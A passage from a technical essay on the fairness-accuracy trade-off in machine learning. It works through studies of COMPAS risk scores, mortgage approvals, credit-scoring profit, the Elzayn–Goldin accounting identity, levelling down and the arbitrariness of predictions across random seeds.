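But this is one small data set. If a fifth of the pupils were in the test set, it would contain about 170 people, and its accuracy would have a standard error of roughly three percentage points, though averaging over splits helps somewhat. The bias is also unusual because it comes from strangers guessing about pupils from limited information, which is more like a manager's first impression of a job applicant than a bank's record of missed payments. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that even the actual outcomes may contain some bias. The experiment shows that biased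 labels can reverse the trade-off in real data, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Arrests and crimes in the COMPAS data

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply the argument to a case where the true outcomes are unknown. Using about 60,000 risk scores from the COMPAS records, they trained classifiers to predict whether the tool rated someone as high or low risk. The tool rated Black defendants as high risk about 2.1 times as often as others. An ordinary logistic regression increased the ratio to 2.7, which they describe as the model amplifying the bias in its data.

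A classifier can amplify a disparity even when every rating in the data is correct. If everyone in one group has a 60% probability of a high-risk rating and everyone in the other has a 40% probability, the most accurate classifier puts the whole first group in the high-risk class and nobody from the second.

They then trained models with different balances between accuracy and demographic parity, and compared the most accurate one with one that had almost no parity gap. In relative terms, accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black defendants (from 76.0% to 52.5%) and by 4.51% for others (from 81.9% to 78.2%). Accuracy here means agreement with COMPAS's own risk category, so these drops measure how far the fair model departs from COMPAS and are weak evidence of how well it predicts crime.

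In a second, more informative comparison, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai corrected the sampling error that Barenstein found, then checked predictions for 1,244 people against records of who reoffended within two years. They did this for both demographic parity and equalized odds.

The article defines a positive prediction as high risk in one place and as low risk in another. Its counts make sense only if positive means low risk, because otherwise the corrected model would rate 98% of people as high risk. The results below use the low-risk definition.

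| | Demographic parity: before | Demographic parity: after | Equalized odds: before | Equalized odds: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffenders predicted low risk | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Other people predicted high risk | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Total errors | 321 | 424 | 292 | 300 |
| People predicted low risk, of 1,244 | 944 | 1,221 | 813 | 1,025 |

The demographic parity model made 103 more errors than the model it replaced, far more than chance would explain. It closed the gap by predicting low risk for almost everyone, and flagged only 20 of the 441 recorded reoffenders, compared with 210 for the earlier model. A court that treated all 1,244 people as low risk would have made 441 errors, 17 more than this model.

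Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the equalized odds results equivalent, but the results are much more favourable to fairness. The number of errors rose by only eight, which could easily be chance. Among people who did not reoffend, the gap between Black and other defendants in the chance of a low-risk prediction fell from 17 points to 5. The gap among reoffenders shrank less, from 26 points to 21, so the model was still far from satisfying equalized odds. The number of each kind of error also changed a great deal, although the total did not. A court that worries more about releasing reoffenders than about detaining harmless people would consider this change a loss.

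### Would better crime data remove the loss?

The authors argue that the extra errors don't necessarily harm society, because the records measure the wrong thing. Courts want to know who will commit a violent crime, but recidivism records mostly show who was arrested again for any offence. Arrests also depend on policing. According to the studies they cite, Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. A model that agrees less with arrest records could therefore agree more with actual behaviour. They accept that a correction could go too far.

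By their published counts, and assuming that nobody moved the other way, the demographic parity correction moved 190 recorded reoffenders into the low-risk class and removed 87 wrong high-risk predictions. If at least 52 of the 190 (27%) had not in fact reoffended, and the other records were right, the corrected model made fewer errors than the original.

Bias against Black people in arrests is unlikely to account for all 103 extra errors, because 21 of them concern defendants who aren't Black.

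The direction of the bias matters too. If police arrest Black drug users more often than white ones, the Black people they arrest may still have broken the law. The records would then be wrong mainly because they miss offences by white people. A model that accurately predicted who would offend would rate more white defendants as high risk, but the corrected model predicted low risk for 99% of defendants who weren't Black. Wrongful arrests of Black people would support the correction better. The paper cites some evidence of these, including lower conviction rates for Black people than their arrest rates for violent crime would suggest.

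The argument about violent crime is stronger, since many people whom police rearrest have not been violent. The corrected model might well make fewer errors than the original if both were judged only on predicting violent crime. But violent rearrests are relatively rare, so a rule that predicted low risk for everyone would also make few errors, though it would be useless for deciding whom to detain. A court needs to know how many violent offenders each model misses and how many harmless people it flags. Readers can't calculate these numbers from the article because its counts don't separate violent offences from others.

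Corbett-Davies and colleagues used arrests for violent crime as their outcome and still estimated a substantial loss from fairness constraints in Broward County, so switching from any crime to violent crime doesn't eliminate the loss. The true loss might be smaller if arrests for violent crime are biased, but the critics would need to show how large that bias is. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that finds no higher rate of violent offending among Black people after controlling for factors such as neighbourhood and socioeconomic conditions. This is relevant to whether race itself causes crime, but the comparison of the groups' overall rates in a risk model doesn't hold those factors constant.

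They make a similar argument about mortgage lending, where the recorded outcome is a lender's past decision.

### Can anyone test the claim?

The obvious objection is that researchers who had unbiased outcomes would have used them in the first place. Wick and colleagues had none and had to simulate them, and Defrance and colleagues describe data sets with both biased and unbiased labels as rare and often small. Without such data, someone can attribute any measured loss of accuracy to bias in the records. In the employer's case, someone could explain a drop from 100% to 92.5% this way whether the correction had found the 150 overlooked people or approved 150 unqualified ones.

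In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) apply the same doubt to evidence for the trade-off. They object that research on the trade-off assumes accuracy can be measured apart from the historical context of the data. If nobody knows how biased the records are, a measured loss of accuracy doesn't establish a real loss either. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the measured trade-off as a fact about the world. But it doesn't make the two explanations equally likely, and there are ways to judge between them.

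Biased records can sometimes rule out a proposed explanation for a difference between groups. Favier and colleagues give an invented example in which every man with a doctorate has a positive label and no man with only a bachelor's degree does. Random mistakes in either direction would have broken this pattern, so the men's recorded base rate of 71% must be right. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have positive labels, so random mistakes could have hidden at most a third of the qualified women. The women's recorded base rate is 27%, which puts their true rate at 41% or less. Anyone who claims that the groups are equally qualified would need another explanation for the difference, such as mistakes that depend on the degree.

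This test needs accurate estimates of the recorded probabilities, and it assumes that mistakes in the records depend only on group and true outcome. Favier and colleagues admit that these conditions are unrealistically strict. Even when the data pass the test, many different amounts of bias may fit them equally well, and each would require different thresholds.

A better measure of the outcome, even for a small sample, would be more convincing. Favier and colleagues describe a US health care algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because the health system had spent less on them for the same needs. Researchers could show this because they had data on patients' health as well as their costs. An employer could similarly ask several trained assessors to review a random sample of past applications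 without seeing names or the original decisions.

Where no better measure of the outcome exists, researchers can still report how many records would have to be wrong to cancel the loss. Suppose a correction makes k more errors than the baseline, judged by the records. The two are in fact equally accurate if, in k/2 of the cases where they disagree, the record is wrong and the correction is right. In the fifty-split test on Adult, influence reweighing lowered accuracy by 1.6 points when the groups were men and women. To reverse that loss, the records would have to be wrong in this way for more than 0.8% of all the people in the test. Some people do misreport their incomes, but it is hard to see why the mistakes would favour the correction so consistently.

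Employers may well have underpaid the women in Adult, but that wouldn't make the records of their incomes wrong. A model meant to predict income really does become less accurate if it predicts a high income for a woman who was underpaid. If an employer used income as a stand-in for ability, the same records would be biased, and the loss of accuracy may not be real.

The argument from label bias is therefore most convincing when the recorded outcome is someone's judgement, such as a hiring decision or a manager's rating. It is less convincing for events such as loan repayments, which banks have good reason to record accurately. Arrests fall in between, since they depend both on what people did and on whom the police chose to pursue.

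## If overall accuracy holds, does anyone or anything else pay?

Overall accuracy counts every correct prediction equally, so a correction can leave it unchanged and still widen a gap that nobody measured, increase errors for a small group, or cost a lender money.

### A fixed total of unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that two kinds of unfairness add up to a total that depends on how well a model predicts. Their result applies to calibrated scores, which means that among people who receive the same score, the share with a positive outcome equals that score. For example, three quarters of borrowers who score 0.75 repay. The scores have to be calibrated for the population as a whole, but they don't have to be calibrated within each group.

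- *Miscalibration within groups* means that people with the same score have different repayment rates depending on their group.
- *Imbalance* means that people with the same outcome have different average scores depending on their group. Among repayers, this is the equivalent of an equal opportunity gap for scores.

Write δ_C for miscalibration and δ_B for imbalance. Each is a weighted sum of differences between the groups, here older minus younger. The weight is the share of the population with a given score or outcome, multiplied by both groups' shares among those people. The identity is

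δ_B + δ_C = MSE × D, where D = P(older | repaid) − P(older | defaulted).

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0). In the lending example, 60 of the 100 repayers and 40 of the 100 defaulters are older, so D is 0.20. If the MSE is also 0.20, the total is 0.04.

Suppose the bank gives 80 of the 200 borrowers a score of 0.25, 40 a score of 0.50 and 80 a score of 0.75. These scores have an MSE of 0.20 if they are calibrated. The table shows two ways to distribute them. Each entry gives the number of borrowers who repaid out of the number who received that score.

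| Score | Calibrated in each group: older | Calibrated in each group: younger | Balanced: older | Balanced: younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 20 | 15 of 60 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 44 |
| 0.50 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| 0.75 | 45 of 60 | 15 of 20 | 36 of 44 | 24 of 36 |

When the scores are calibrated in each group, borrowers who repay have an average score of 0.67 if they are older and 0.50 if they are younger, while those who default average 0.50 and 0.33. Each gap is one sixth and has a weight of 0.12, so the two add up to an imbalance of 0.04. When the scores are balanced, repayers average 0.60 and defaulters 0.40 in both groups, but older borrowers are more likely to repay than younger ones with the same score, and the miscalibration is 0.04.

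The proof splits up the covariance between group and outcome. Let G be 1 for older borrowers, Y the outcome and Z the score.

1. Cov(Y, G) = Cov(Z, G) + δ_C. The score captures part of the association between group and outcome, and the rest remains among people with the same score.
2. Cov(Z, G) = δ_B + D × Var(Z). Part of the association between group and score remains among people with the same outcome, and the rest comes from the groups' different outcomes.
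3. Cov(Y, G) = D × Var(Y), because the outcome has only two values.
4. Combining these gives δ_B + δ_C = D × (Var(Y) − Var(Z)). For a calibrated score, the difference between the variances equals the MSE.

In the example, this is 0.20 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.04.

D depends only on the population, so a correction that leaves the MSE unchanged also leaves the total unchanged. Any net reduction in imbalance then adds the same amount to miscalibration. Lowering the MSE to 0.15 would reduce the total to 0.03, while a correction that raised the MSE to 0.22 would increase the total to 0.044. Accuracy and total fairness therefore rise together, though accuracy may still conflict with one particular criterion.

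Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that a score can be calibrated within each group and balanced for both outcomes only in special cases. This well-known impossibility result follows directly, because if δ_B and δ_C are both zero, then MSE × D must be zero too, which means that either the score predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

The identity also applies to classifiers. Elzayn and Goldin treat the repayment rates of approved and refused borrowers as two scores, which are calibrated by construction. The bank's original classifier and the version that closed the equal opportunity gap were both 75.5% accurate, but they divided the total differently.

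| | Baseline | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| Imbalance | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| Miscalibration | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Total | 0.037 | 0.037 |

Before the correction, 80% of approved older borrowers and 73% of approved younger ones repaid. Afterwards, the rate was still 80% for older borrowers and had fallen to 65% for younger ones. The correction did not reduce accuracy, but it widened the gap between the two groups in how likely an approved borrower was to repay.

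### What the identity leaves open

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank datasets. They trained four kinds of model on increasing numbers of features and recalibrated the scores. As the error fell, the total fell almost exactly as predicted. Since the identity is a theorem, the result mainly confirms that it holds well enough in samples of ordinary size.

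In their tests on COMPAS, fairness methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. These methods also raised total unfairness because they predicted less well. When the researchers penalised only the imbalance among people with positive outcomes, the imbalance among people with negative outcomes grew until it changed direction. On some of the other data sets, both kinds of unfairness decreased. The researchers did not test influence reweighing.

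The identity requires calibration across the whole population, which can fail when the population changes. It also adds signed differences, so unfairness in opposite directions cancels. If the average score in the example were the same for both groups, as a version of demographic parity for scores would require, step 1 would give a miscalibration of 0.05, and the imbalance would be −0.01, in favour of younger borrowers. Switching to the balanced scores in the table would then reduce both kinds of unfairness without changing the MSE. Such an improvement is still possible when a model has errors that offset each other.

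Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal squared error either. Suppose a quarter of people have positive outcomes. A classifier that predicts a negative outcome for everyone is right 75% of the time. So is one that predicts a positive outcome for a quarter of people and is correct for half of them. If each person's score is the share of positive outcomes among people with the same prediction, the mean squared error is 0.188 for the first classifier and 0.167 for the second.

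### Losses within a small group

Overall accuracy can hold steady even when accuracy falls sharply for one group. Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2023), in *AI and Housing Discrimination*, trained a model on 2019 US mortgage applications to predict which ones lenders had approved. They then retrained it with a standard correction for demographic parity and tested both versions on 572,326 applications.

| | Before | After |
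|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, Black applicants | 10.7% | 28.4% |
| Approval rate, other applicants | 28.1% | 29.8% |
| Accuracy, Black applicants | 92.6% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy, other applicants | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Accuracy, everyone | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Approvals that lenders had refused | 4,551 | 21,039 |

The approval gap fell from 17.40 points to 1.46. Overall accuracy fell by 2.8 points, but accuracy for Black applicants fell by almost 15. They were under 8% of the applicants, so this drop lowered overall accuracy by only 1.1 points. On a test set the size of German Credit's, a change of 1.1 points could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

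The false positive rate rose from 1.3% to 5.9% of the applications that lenders had refused. Zou and Khern-am-nuai conclude that the correction left Black applicants, white applicants and lenders all worse off, but their figures don't establish this for Black applicants. Those figures imply that the model's wrong approvals of Black applicants rose from about 45 to about 7,170, while its wrong refusals fell from about 3,220 to about 2,570. Nearly all the lost accuracy therefore comes from loans that lenders had refused but the corrected model would approve.

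The average approved loan for Black applicants also fell, from $258,250 to $163,820. But the model only approves or refuses applications, so the average probably fell because the model approved more small loans. The total amount approved for Black applicants rose by about two thirds.

The correction also seems to have caused more errors than necessary. About 60% of the extra errors involved other applicants, mostly people whom lenders had refused and the corrected model approved. Approving them did nothing to close the gap, so a method that left the decisions about them unchanged would have lost less accuracy.

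The best reply is that the records contain lenders' decisions but not repayments. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai later argued that lenders should not worry about the lost accuracy, because the outcomes the model learns from are racially skewed. But without repayment data, nobody can tell whether the additional loans would have been repaid.

That matters to borrowers as well as lenders. In *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, Blandin and Kash (2021) point out that fairness criteria usually count every approval as a benefit, although a loan can harm someone who defaults. They propose comparing how often each group's members reach an acceptable level of welfare. In the lending example, closing the equal opportunity gap meant approving 16 more younger borrowers, of whom eight repaid and eight defaulted. Under demographic parity, all 16 count as benefiting, whereas under a welfare measure, eight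 might count as benefiting and eight as harmed.

### The lender's profit

In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) measured what corrections cost lenders. They applied eight fairness methods to seven credit data sets, splitting applicants into two groups at age 25. They assumed that each euro lent earns about 27 cents if the borrower repays, and their assumptions about defaults imply an average loss of about the same size.

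The table compares four of the methods with uncorrected models. All the changes are relative, and the last column refers to equalized odds.

| Method | Change in AUC | Change in profit | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalty | +0.4% | −4.3% | 9% |
| Repair of the features | +0.8% | −10.6% | 5% |
| Group weights | −3.2% | −23.0% | 61% |
| Changing uncertain decisions | −8.6% | −30.7% | 75% |

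The penalty and the repair slightly improved the models' ability to rank applicants, as measured by AUC, but profit still fell. AUC covers the whole ranking, while profit depends on which applicants are above the lender's threshold. The lending example showed that profit can fall while accuracy holds, but Kozodoi and colleagues did not report accuracy, so their results don't show how often this happens.

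These averages may overstate how much profit must be lost, because they include combinations of methods and models that perform badly. When Kozodoi and colleagues kept only the best combinations of profit and fairness, they could reduce the gap to below 0.2 with an average loss of 4.9% of profit. Closing the gap completely meant losing more than 35%. This fits the earlier argument that losses are small for the first changes near a threshold and grow with later ones.

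The 4.9% figure is somewhat optimistic, because the best combinations were chosen using test results. A limit of 0.2 is also lenient, since the uncorrected bank in the lending example, with an average equalized odds gap of 0.175, would already meet it. Still, a lender can avoid an unexpected loss by using profit as its measure of utility from the start. For influence reweighing, this could mean replacing the ordinary validation loss with one that weights mistakes by their cost.

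### Levelling down

A gap also shrinks if the better-off group gets worse results. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down when the loss to one group doesn't help the other. Their example is a cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. The hospital can find more of these cases by lowering the threshold for Black patients. It can close any remaining gap by raising the threshold for white patients, but then it misses cancers it would have found, and no Black patient benefits.

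A method that minimises the loss of accuracy will take approvals away from the better-off group, because moving both groups' thresholds part of the way loses less accuracy than moving one threshold all the way.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits and found that it raised one group's rates and lowered the other's. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most methods improved equal opportunity by reducing the true positive rate in every group. A researcher who reports only accuracy and the gap between groups will not notice either pattern.

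Lower rates are sometimes justified. Mittelstadt and colleagues don't object to losses that are necessary to help someone, as when a programme has a fixed number of places. They also describe how Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a dispute over same-sex marriage, temporarily withholding a benefit from everyone to extend it later. Missing more cancers serves no such purpose, but in lending, a lower approval rate might spare some people from loans they could not repay.

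They propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. On Adult, they gradually raised the minimum share of each group that the classifier had to predict as high earners. The women's rate rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. This closed the gap without lowering the men's rate, but it reduced accuracy more. They showed this only on training data, so the rates might differ somewhat for new people.

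*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equal expected benefits with a separate baseline for each group, based on what that group would receive without a fairness requirement. A bank could add a similar condition to the definition of cost-free by requiring that no group's true positive rate falls below its original level. The correction in the lending example meets this condition because it leaves every decision about older borrowers unchanged. The condition does not protect younger borrowers who receive loans and default, so the bank would need a separate limit on their number.

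### Less consistent decisions

Even if every group benefits, decisions about individuals can become more arbitrary. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained models on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. They then applied fairness corrections and measured how much each person's score varied between models.

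On Brazilian exam data, the corrections cut the average equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, scores became more consistent across models for about half of the students but much less consistent for the rest. In a data set on American high school students, the corrected models' predictions for about 20% of students were almost as arbitrary as a coin toss. Another method produced models that agreed on 90% of the Brazilian students, so a correction doesn't have to make predictions this inconsistent.

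A fairness limit can make some decisions arbitrary by ruling out the single best model. In one example, the most accurate threshold is 0, but its gap between groups is 0.15, above the limit of 0.10. The two best permitted thresholds, one below 0 and one above, are equally accurate and equally fair. Anyone whose score falls between them is approved under one and refused under the other, and neither accuracy nor fairness gives the bank a reason to choose.

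*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) also found that predictions varied more under a fairness constraint in tests on a corrected version of the German Credit dataset. In face-image data, inconsistent predictions were about twice as common for Asian people as for any other racial group. A correction could therefore narrow the gap in average results while one group still faces more arbitrary decisions.

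Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of many corrected models. They prove that two such averages become more likely to agree as the number of models grows. On the Brazilian data, averaging 30 models made the scores about as consistent as those of the uncorrected models, and the fairness gap stayed small. They could not prove that an average of fair models is always fair, so a bank would have to check. Averaging makes the bank's decisions about borderline applicants less dependent on chance, but it doesn't provide better evidence about them.

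Influence reweighing avoids this source of chance when it uses logistic regression, whose training doesn't depend on a seed. A different sample of past borrowers could still change which examples it deletes and which applicants a bank refuses. The bank could test for this by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data and counting how many applicants get a different decision.
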